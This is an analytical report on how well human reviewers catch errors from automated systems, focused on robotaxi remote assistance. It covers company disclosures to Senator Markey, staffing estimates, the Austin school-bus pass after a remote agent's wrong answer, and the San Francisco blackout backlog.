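A manager who watched only the total would see no change, while the number of errors reaching the public more than tripled. The true error rate could be even higher, because reviewers who trust the machine will probably reverse fewer good decisions too. If f fell from 2% to 1% over the same period, an overturn rate of 5% would mean that 10.3% of decisions were wrong. The overturn rate may also rise when the machine has not changed, because reviewers are nervous after a well-publicized accident.

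It is hard to establish whether reviewers grow more trusting over months. One of the twelve people Dissanayake's team interviewed beforehand described this happening: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Workers in Beck's experiment did not respond to how good the first three suggestions were, but an hour-long experiment cannot show how trust changes over a year.

The formula covers only the decisions that somebody reviews and doesn't address which ones reach a reviewer. It also requires reviewers who are clearly better than chance. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the gap between s and f is small. With f at 2%, an error of one percentage point in q shifts the estimate by 1.5 points if s is 70%, but by 12.5 points if s is 10%. If q falls below f, the estimate turns negative (*A Priori Determination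 of the Pretest Probability*, 2024), which means that one of the inputs is wrong. An overturn rate near zero may mean that the machine is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a near-zero rate from a weak checker is uninformative about the true rate.

### Measuring the reviewers

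An employer can estimate s and f by planting test cases, as Evans and colleagues did. It puts decisions it already knows to be right or wrong into the ordinary queue, then counts how many of each reviewers overturn. To disguise the planted cases, the researchers had to invent names and identity numbers and attach a plausible medical history to each image. They also had to keep the results out of the official record, and they had the radiologists' consent. None of the radiologists reported recognizing a planted case. A robotaxi company would have to use recorded or simulated requests, so that no car acted on a planted mistake.

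A catch rate estimated from a modest number of planted cases is very uncertain. Fifteen misses out of 50 are compatible with a catch rate from about 56% to 81%. With q at 5% and f at 2%, that puts the machine's error rate between 3.8% and 5.6%, which may be precise enough to track a trend. The results can't be used to judge individuals, because each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 cases.

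The choice of planted errors matters more. Beck's workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules to recognize. A company that planted only misspellings would estimate s at 82% and the machine's error rate at about 3.8%, but if the machine's real mistakes were all about rules, the true rate would be 10.3%. The company also cannot plant a kind of error that nobody there has thought of.

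Planting can also change the behavior it measures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets made people better at finding rare ones. An employer might welcome that, but the measured s then applies only while the planting continues. Planting may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they made people report more targets that weren't there.

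An employer can instead use blind second review, in which a second person judges a random sample of decisions without seeing what the machine or the first reviewer decided, and a senior colleague settles any disagreements. The sample contains real errors, and the employer can measure p directly, along with s and f. The first decision has to be hidden because seeing it makes the second reviewer more likely to agree with it. Sossavi's radiologists, who did see it, left more than half of the wrong readings unchanged.

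This takes far more labor. At an error rate of 4.4%, a second reviewer has to read over 1,100 decisions to come across 50 errors. A company can apply the measured s and f to its whole log until the next audit, but this works only if reviewers behave the same way throughout, and growing trust changes how they behave.

Two people can also make the same mistake. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 scans checked for bleeding inside the skull. AI tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist had found 16 of them, but the other eight would have gone unnoticed without the AI. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, distinguish random lapses from errors that happen whenever a target appears in a particular place in a particular scene. A second look can catch the lapses but helps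 much less with the other kind, so blind review tends to overstate both the reviewers' performance and the machine's accuracy.

### From the laboratory to the shift

Many participants in these experiments had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers judging matters they had no knowledge of or stake in. Paid staff who know their job may resist bad advice better than the average participant did, although the radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan knew their jobs and still followed bad advice.

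A trial with real patients is somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who did not, so the doctors were evidently not copying it. But such a trial cannot establish how many wrong assessments a doctor would reject. Error counts from real X-ray experiments are less reassuring. In three experiments run by AI agents and a human together, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors, according to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026). The agents caught many errors themselves, so the human had no chance to detect some of the rest.

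Other features of the experiments could make people seem better or worse at catching errors than they are at work. Experimenters plant many errors, three cases in six for the physicians and 12 in 40 for the radiologists, which gives participants a better chance to grow suspicious than a worker whose machine is right 95% of the time. But Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect is stronger when people learn after every trial whether they were right. Few exception handlers ever learn that, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how much the rarity of errors affects them.

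The biggest gap in this research is the effect of time targets. Evidence is mixed on whether hurried reviewers accept more wrong decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the influence of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. Caruso's team found no reliable effect of time limits on the low-prevalence effect, though experiments with strict limits often use simpler pictures. A few minutes of timed work is also unlike a job where a supervisor reviews handling times every week. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. An employer could run its own test by planting the same mix of cases in a quiet week and a busy one, then comparing how many errors its staff catch.

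## What robotaxi companies disclose about remote assistance

Robotaxi companies already test their remote staff to some extent. In letters from seven companies to Senator Markey, Zoox wrote that it regularly tests and audits its assistants, and Waymo wrote that it samples its agents' work for quality, but neither gave any results. The companies described in detail how a remote session works and how they hire the staff, but none would say how often its cars need remote help.

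### From request to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car's software sends the remote staff a question about which lane the cones close, and Waymo's system passes it to an available agent whom the company has certified for that type of request. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and rewind to see how the scene developed. Questions like this have only a few possible answers, so replying is much like answering a multiple-choice question.

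The easiest requests are checks on whether the car is empty or clean. In the hardest, the agent proposes a path. On one narrow, blocked street, an agent guided a Waymo car to use a private driveway to make way for a truck, which the software does not normally do. The software may have interpreted the street correctly and lacked only permission to use the driveway. May Mobility similarly describes its agents' whole job as suggesting or approving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behavior. Requests for permission make failures harder to count, because the number of requests depends on how strict the company's rules are.

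Every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's letter refers to a video in which an agent suggests a route and the car holds back because a cyclist is about to ride into its path. This safeguard works well when the advice conflicts with something the sensors can detect. It is much weaker when the agent is wrong about what the software could not work out, because the software then has little to check the answer against. A Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, and Markey's office cites that case as a reason to doubt the assurances.

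If advice does not get the car moving, Waymo and Motional can send someone to it.

### When the remote worker drives

Tesla's remote staff have more power over the car. According to Tesla's letter, they can move it a short distance forward or back, restart its systems and change its route. If everything else has failed, they may drive it. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field worker to reach it.

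Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move off the road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

If Tesla really uses remote driving only as a last resort, each instance is much stronger evidence that the software could not cope than a question about cones is. Tesla has not told the senator how many instances there have been. Outsiders learn of them mainly when one ends in a crash that Tesla must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counted five such crashes by October 2026 and observed that every remote takeover in the data had ended in a collision. But the data consist of crash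 reports, so they leave out takeovers that ended safely. Five crashes would be alarming if there had been ten takeovers but not if there had been fifty thousand, and only Tesla can say which number is closer to the total.

Crashes involving Tesla's remote operators were hard to find at first. Two happened in Austin, in July 2025 and January 2026, but Tesla had asked NHTSA to redact parts of its reports, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) points out that a third crash, in Houston, was the first that Tesla formally coded as remote operation, so a search by that code would have missed the two in Austin.

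### Fourteen questions

In letters dated February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox the same 14 questions (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In one, he asked how often remote sessions take place, for example per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of them a person's input changes the vehicle's driving plan.

The companies answered the questions about personnel most fully. Waymo wrote that 45% of its agents take a random drug and alcohol test every three months, and May Mobility gave its shift times to the minute. Asked how often its vehicles use remote assistance, Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied that its rate changes constantly and that, without a common standard, its numbers "could be misleading". Nuro declined to give specifics that might create security vulnerabilities, compromise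 privacy or disclose proprietary information. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. Zoox and Motional described their systems without giving a rate, and Tesla skipped the question.

The companies were also asked to list every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Zoox referred to its public crash reports. Aurora repeated that its staff do not operate the trucks, but that does not rule out bad advice. Nuro reported no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles, without saying whether remote assistance had played a part in any others. Tesla again did not answer, although both Austin crashes had already happened.

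The companies were more willing to discuss *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. The senator's office put together these one-way figures from the letters and from later correspondence:

| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 usually, 500 at worst |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 (median) |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 (median) |
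| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | no figure |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey finds this range worrying and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. When an agent needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer, the extra tenth of a second from being in the Philippines makes little difference. Latency matters most for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive the cars remotely, but Tesla gave no latency figure.

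The senator also asked for the average and longest times a vehicle waits before a person starts on its request. This is a better question because long waits would reveal a shortage of staff. Waymo replied that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Neither the letters nor the senator's report gives the longest wait, which would have reflected the backlog during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

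On March 31, Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff and said legislation would follow, according to his office.

### What 70 agents can reveal

Waymo was the only company to tell the senator how many remote agents it has on duty. In February 2026, about 70 agents served 3,000 vehicles, which by Waymo's count drove over four million miles a week. If Waymo won't publish how often its vehicles request help, an outsider may be able to work it out from these figures.

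There are about 43 vehicles for each agent. Averaged over the 168 hours in a week, the fleet covers about 23,800 miles an hour, or 340 miles for each agent on duty. If we guess that a request takes 30 seconds, an agent who never stopped working could handle 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles of driving. That is the most often the cars could be getting help. If the agents were busy only a tenth of the time, they would handle one request per 28 miles.

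Changing the guesses changes the answer enormously:

| Agent's time per request | Always busy | Busy half the time | Busy a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles | 1.9 miles | 9.4 miles |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 5.7 miles | 28 miles |
| 2 minutes | 11 miles | 23 miles | 113 miles |

Waymo's figures therefore fit a fleet that gets help every mile and a fleet that gets help every hundred miles.

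A large pool of agents can be busy and still answer within seconds, so the top of that range is more plausible than it may seem. By the Erlang C formula, which call centers use to plan staffing, if 70 agents spent 80% of their time on 30-second requests, only about one request in twenty would have to wait. The cars would then be getting help every 3.5 miles. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that any agent can take any request. But Waymo's agents can take only the types of request they are certified for, and the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and the police. Demand also presumably peaks at certain hours. So Waymo probably needs more spare capacity than the formula suggests, though how much more is another guess.

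All these rates count only requests that take up an agent's time, and Waymo says most requests end before an agent answers. If nine in ten ended that way, the cars would be sending ten times as many requests as the table implies.

The website Human Progress cites Waymo's ratio as evidence that the system handles "the vast majority of driving situations on its own". The ratio shows that nobody is secretly driving the cars, since one person cannot drive 43 of them, but the cars may still need help often. A ratio may also reflect regulation rather than technology. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs. A company under that rule would have needed the same staff however good its software was.

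The February figures are also becoming outdated. Waymo was operating in six US cities then and had reached 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A series of figures over time would be more useful than a single one. If miles per agent-hour doubled while waiting times stayed the same, a regulator could ask whether the cars needed less human time per mile or the agents had less slack.

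### What Cruise disclosed

One robotaxi company, Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors, did once disclose how often its cars needed help. In November 2023, after The New York Times had reported on the company's remote staff, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that people were assisting the cars 2–4% of the time in complex urban environments. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes this comment. It also reports that a spokesperson then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically took place every four to five miles, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The Times had put the figure at every 2.5 to five miles, according to Michigan Public (2023).

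Cruise's figures can be used to check the guesses about Waymo. Assuming an average speed of 10 mph, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles. Two to four percent of that is roughly 30 to 70 seconds, so 30 seconds is a reasonable, though perhaps short, estimate for the length of a session. If 15 to 20 cars each need help 2–4% of the time, they keep one assistant busy for 30–80% of a shift. If Waymo's agents were equally busy with 30-second requests, they would be helping a car every 3.5 to 9.4 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but the staffing figures aren't enough to establish that.

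Vogt added that the rate was already low enough that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further." This may have been a sound business judgment, but it also means that a company has little financial reason to remove the causes of the requests when human help is cheap. The failures that are easiest for staff to absorb may therefore last the longest, and an outside count could matter most for those failures.

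When Cruise gave these figures, it had already recalled and grounded nearly 1,000 vehicles after a collision with a pedestrian. California's DMV accused the company of handing over the full video only ten days later and only when asked, but Cruise disputed this. Vogt had left by mid-November, Michigan Public reports. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on personal vehicles.

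The collision and the dispute over the video damaged Cruise's reputation, and the disclosure did not help. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, safety researcher Phil Koopman recalls that people treated the frequent interventions as something of a scandal. He thinks they were wrong to, since other companies also use remote staff, with good reason. Any company that considered publishing its intervention rate in 2026 would have remembered the headlines about Cruise. If seven companies had to publish their rates at once, none would face the news coverage alone.

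### From session log to software

Each session gives the developer a recording of a scene that the software had trouble with and a person's judgment about it. Machine-learning engineers call that judgment a *label*, the answer the software should learn to give. A recording of the oddly placed cones with the agent's answer, "left lane closed", is a labeled example. Motional describes the process most clearly in its letter, where it explains that human-reviewed path plans, combined with the vehicle's data from the scene, can become "high-confidence training data" for the whole fleet. The declining share of Motional's requests that involve static obstacles is the only figure in the seven letters that ties a type of request to a change in the software.

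However, a wrong answer from the agent produces a wrong training label. The risk may be greatest when the agent only approves a plan that the software proposed, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions. If the agent approves a bad plan, the software would learn from its own mistake as if it were correct. Motional calls its plans human-reviewed but does not say whether anyone other than the agent checks them.

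Developers can also turn recordings into simulations and replay a scene to a new version of the software to see whether it still sends a request. This would directly test whether they had removed the cause of the request or only answered it again. The letters, however, mostly describe simulations for training people, at both Waymo and May Mobility.

The remaining evidence of learning is less specific. Nuro, like Aurora, says it reviews its sessions to make improvements. Waymo says its rate of requests per mile is falling but gives neither a starting figure nor a current one. The companies themselves are the only public source for these claims. The testing firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and spent several days at one of its centers. Waymo says the auditors examined training, daily operations and whether agents were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them. It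 does not say whether the auditors traced any requests to a resulting software change.

A car does not request help when its software makes a mistake with high confidence, so a developer who learns only from these logs will improve the software mainly in situations where it already detects its own uncertainty. Koopman lists "knowing when the robotaxi does not know what to do" among the problems the industry still has to solve. Tesla's logs may include a few such mistakes, because its staff also talk to riders who ask for help, and a rider may notice what the software missed.

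This also makes a falling request rate hard to interpret. Requests per mile drop when the software gets better at reading cones, but also when engineers let it proceed with less certainty. Both changes would look the same in Waymo's statistic. Telling them apart would require knowing whether mistakes made without a request had become more common over the same period, and the session log doesn't include those mistakes.

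### Whether to publish the counts

A raw count of requests can mislead in the same way as California's old count of deactivations. Suppose one company's cars send ten requests per 100 miles but would have been stuck without an answer only once. Another company's cars send two over the same distance and would have been stuck both times. The first company looks five times worse, although its cars need help half as often. If regulators or journalists ranked companies by this count, the easiest way for a company to improve its rank would be to make its cars less cautious.

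Waymo's claim that its cars resolve most requests themselves has a similar weakness. A car that needs 20 seconds to work out an answer will resolve the request itself if the agent takes 30 seconds to reply, but not if the agent takes five. Slower staff would therefore raise the share of requests that the software resolves, making the cars seem more independent. Sometimes the obstacle also moves, and Waymo itself notes in its explanation of the system that changes around the car can remedy the situation.

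The senator's February letter cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements in over 600,000 miles for 2020. The letter calls the discrepancy unexplained. One possible explanation is that answering a car's query leaves the automated system on, so it would not count as a disengagement. Without a definition from Waymo, outsiders cannot tell whether that accounts for the gap.

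May Mobility says the figures are not comparable because no standard exists. If so, the industry needs one. The second half of the senator's question, about sessions that alter the driving plan, was a step toward a standard, but no company answered it. A measure based on that question would still miss some failures. When an agent approves the car's own plan, the plan does not change, but the car might have stayed stopped indefinitely without the approval. A more useful measure would be the number of requests per 1,000 miles in which the car could not continue until a person answered, along with how long the car waited in the slowest one percent of those requests.

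Competition is a better reason for secrecy, since a detailed breakdown by city and type of scene could help a rival, but an annual average for the whole fleet would reveal much less. Waymo's stated objection was to putting the data in a letter that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections", which would not stop it from giving the data to NHTSA in confidence. Nuro could also do this despite its security concerns. Someone who knew both the request rate and the number of agents might estimate how many stranded cars would overwhelm the agents, but a regulator could keep those figures confidential. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complained that driverless-car companies have to report little safety data to NHTSA.

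How outsiders could use the numbers depends on what they want to know. After the Cruise disclosures, AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Rethinking “driverless cars”* that nearly all comparisons between human drivers and driverless cars had involved cars with some unknown amount of human help. In its letter, Waymo claims that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers had in the same areas. The software and the agents produced that record together. The agents probably contributed little to avoiding crashes, because Waymo does not design its requests for help to avoid collisions in real time, and a car about to hit something cannot wait several seconds for advice. A passenger who wants to know whether the ride is safe can reasonably look at the combined record.

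A city that expects the fleet to triple needs to know more than that. If requests per mile halve while mileage triples, the agents will have 50% more requests to answer, and someone will have to hire and train additional agents before the cars arrive. The city would also benefit from knowing which requests come from its own streets. If a badly marked lane closure stops thirty cars a day, the road crew could fix it, but so far only the company knows where the cars stopped.

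## Road incidents in which remote assistants took part

Robotaxi companies publish almost nothing about individual remote sessions, but officials can ask for the records after a public incident. Two incidents from the winter of 2025–26 are documented almost minute by minute. A remote agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer during the one in Austin, and agents could not answer fast enough during the one in San Francisco.

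### "No" from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that signal other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction on the street, which has two through lanes each way and no median.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described what happened next in a preliminary account on March 3. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. Waymo's software sent the company's remote staff a question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went by in the lane next to the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car and then the car behind it drove past the bus with the stop arms still out,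 without a crash.

The software had done well until that reply, stopping where several human drivers had not and requesting help when uncertain. The agent's correction turned a lawful stop into an illegal pass. In Sossavi's mammogram experiment, second readers reversed about 5% of correct first readings, so a service that handles enough requests will presumably produce some wrong corrections like this one.

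NTSB has not explained why the agent said no, so any explanation is still a guess. The video may have been poor, or the agent may have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus's signals were off. It would also help to know how often the right answer to this question is yes. If most of the questions are about parked buses, agents get used to answering "No" and may miss the rare bus with its signals on. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in April 2026.

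### How the district found out

The session would have looked normal in a list of handling times, since the car sent a question, an agent answered it, and the car moved on.

The evidence came from cameras on the bus. In 2024 the Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras automatically send footage to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff pick out likely offenses. The district's police then decide which ones are violations and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes this process and lists the January 12 incident among the violations found through it. The district announced the incident in a statement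 on January 14. None of these accounts identifies who first spotted it, but the district very probably learned of it within two days because of the cameras.

The footage showed a Waymo car stop for a bus and then go, which exposed the failure but not its cause. Other Waymo cars had done the same that autumn on the software's decision alone, so viewers could not tell that a remote agent had been involved. The agent's part became public only when the NTSB released its account, seven weeks after the incident. Finding the cause had required an investigator with access to Waymo's side of the exchange.

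The bus drivers had not reported the earlier passes, though they presumably had a good view of them. "We did not get any sort of notification," the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district reviewed its footage only after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The drivers probably saw little reason to report one more illegal pass, since the district had 10,000 to 12,000 a year before the cameras were installed. NHTSA learned of the problem in a similar way. Its *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that opened its investigation that October, gives media reports as the prompt.

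### A recall for a different fault

Waymo's field monitoring had picked up the problem earlier, in an event that drew no citation. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates this first known event to September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on before the stop arm had folded in. In October, engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and traced it to a recent software release. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software in some cars waiting for a school bus classified them as blocking the bus, and they drove off.

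Waymo updated the cars between November 5 and 17, and on December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 citations linked to the fault. This is a much better example of a company diagnosing a fault from scattered events than anything in its letter to Senator Markey.

But the remedy dealt with cars that drive off when they should stay stopped. On January 12, the car stayed stopped until a remote agent told it that the signals were off. The recall report does not mention remote assistance, and the remedy is entirely software. Even if the new software had fully fixed the old fault, the agent could still have sent the car past the bus.

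Waymo received NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3, about six weeks before the agent in Novi answered "No". In its first question, NHTSA asked what role remote assistance plays at stopped school buses and how the software or the remote staff decide that a car may proceed. The agency also asked for video of any remote session connected with an incident, an explanation of how Waymo first learned of each incident, and documents on how the company changes its remote-assistance interface.

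The school district also tried to help with the software. In early December it lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News. Recordings of different buses' lights might well help the software recognize them, but they would not have exposed the January problem unless the test also included remote agents answering questions about what they saw. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 on school mornings and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoons. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, and the January 12 incident happened during those morning hours.

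By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. In a November 20 memo, its lawyer had taken five of them as proof that the software update did not work, because they came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo said the update was in place. Those five are weaker evidence than that, because Waymo was installing the software until November 17 and some of the cars may not have had it yet. That does not explain the violations in December and January. In the spring, NTSB added another pass, which happened on March 25, to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

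On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents the agency knew of happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The query will look for the causes of those later incidents. If wrong answers from remote agents explain several of them, Waymo will need to change the question agents are asked, the video they see or the training they receive, and another update to the driving software could again fail to fix the cause.

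The agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March. That would be an improvement, but schools close for part of that period, and a citation requires a camera or police officer to witness the violation.

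The district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers by January, and five human drivers passed the same bus on January 12. Pickford responded that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Waymo is a single registered owner with a whole fleet on the road. But it is reasonable to expect a company that can update every car in two weeks to learn from a citation at least as well as a motorist does.

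### Too many questions in San Francisco

Three weeks before the Austin incident, on December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation caused the San Francisco power cut that left Waymo's agents with a backlog of requests. When a car sends an agent a request to confirm that it can cross a junction with dark signals, it waits there for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis in the state, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It reported no notable trouble at dark signals during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars sat at junctions while traffic built up around them.

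The city's account has more people in it. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) draws on the records of the fire, police, transit and emergency departments. Two news reports fill in details: Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* has the first complaint to 311, the city's non-emergency line, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) has the mayor's text messages. Put together with Waymo's times, they give this sequence:

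| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 2:30 | A caller reports a stalled Waymo car to 311 |
| About 5:00 | Requests to Waymo's agents surge and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders about the ambulance |
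| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a fire truck on Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the fire crew |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of Waymo cars than at any other time that day |

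The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A city transit vehicle stuck behind a Waymo car lost 41 minutes.

The city and Waymo disagree about when the trouble began. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing that problems with the fleet started "almost immediately". The car at the substation and the first 311 call support her account. They don't quite contradict Waymo, because its claim was about cars crossing dark signals, and a car can get in a fire crew's way for other reasons. Still, Waymo's account alone would give the impression that the afternoon was calm.

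### What each side counted

During those eleven hours, Waymo's cars had 1,593 stoppage events, or nearly two for every car in the area. The commission uses this term for a stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these events, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 cases according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a hearing the city held in March.

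The city's records contain 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most were reported through 311, and a few came from 911 calls, fire officials and transit drivers. The city recorded about one incident for every 38 stoppages. This ratio is rough because the two counts cover slightly different hours and a quarter of the city's incidents involved more than one car. Many of the stops must have been short or out of the way. Waymo points out that the stoppage total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic or by other drivers, and that nobody can tell without reviewing each stop whether the agent's help was necessary.

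City staff also recorded less than they saw. Transit controllers mentioned more blocked vehicles than anyone wrote down. SFMTA says its staff put running the buses ahead of documenting incidents, and it considers its own figures significant undercounts. As on Tucker and Edmondson's wards, staff had little time to report problems, and the blackout, the fleet's worst day, left them even less. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city had documented at least four.

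Waymo was also hard to reach. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called its first-responder hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed both the remote agents and the hotline.

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale on June 8, 2025. During an emergency that day, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text. The city knew six months before the larger incident that the hotline could fail, and Waymo should have known too.

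### A queue as an alarm

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic signals rise suddenly. This means the company now treats its remote staff's workload as evidence about its cars as well as a staffing problem.

An example with invented numbers shows why that is useful. Suppose 20 agents serve a city and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 36 requests arrive each minute, a car waits about eight seconds on average, by the Erlang C formula used earlier for Waymo's staffing. If 44 arrive, the backlog grows by four cars a minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge in San Francisco and the suspension of service, 220 cars are waiting and a new request takes five and a half minutes to reach an agent. In practice the backlog would grow more slowly, because a waiting car sends no further requests.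 But an increase of less than a quarter in requests is enough to turn a short pause into a blocked junction.

To people on the street, nothing seems wrong until the agents reach their limit. Requests could rise from 20 a minute to 36 with barely any delay to the cars, because the agents would handle all the extra requests. The company can see the increase throughout, and unlike a nurse's report or a cleaner's radio call, the request count does not depend on a busy person deciding that something is worth mentioning.

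The alert tracks only one kind of request, so it might miss a citywide problem of another kind, such as flooded streets. Because it responds to sudden rises, it can also miss a gradual one, for instance if each software update made the cars slightly more hesitant. The total number of requests grows with the fleet, so Waymo would have to compare requests with miles driven to notice a gradual increase. The alert also can't detect a remote assistant's wrong answer, like the one in Austin, because a wrong answer doesn't change the length of the queue.

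The alert also goes only to Waymo. At a conference with the commission on January 9, 2026, the company claimed that its stoppage data were confidential. Three weeks later it released the totals "voluntarily", without giving up the claim for its regular quarterly reports. At the city's hearing in March it declined to say how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot tell short stops from long ones. San Francisco wants the number, length and location of such stops so that it can plan for an earthquake. Waymo argues that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to take up, since the company had already made improvements, including the alert, a way of marking areas without power so that cars send fewer queries, more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems.

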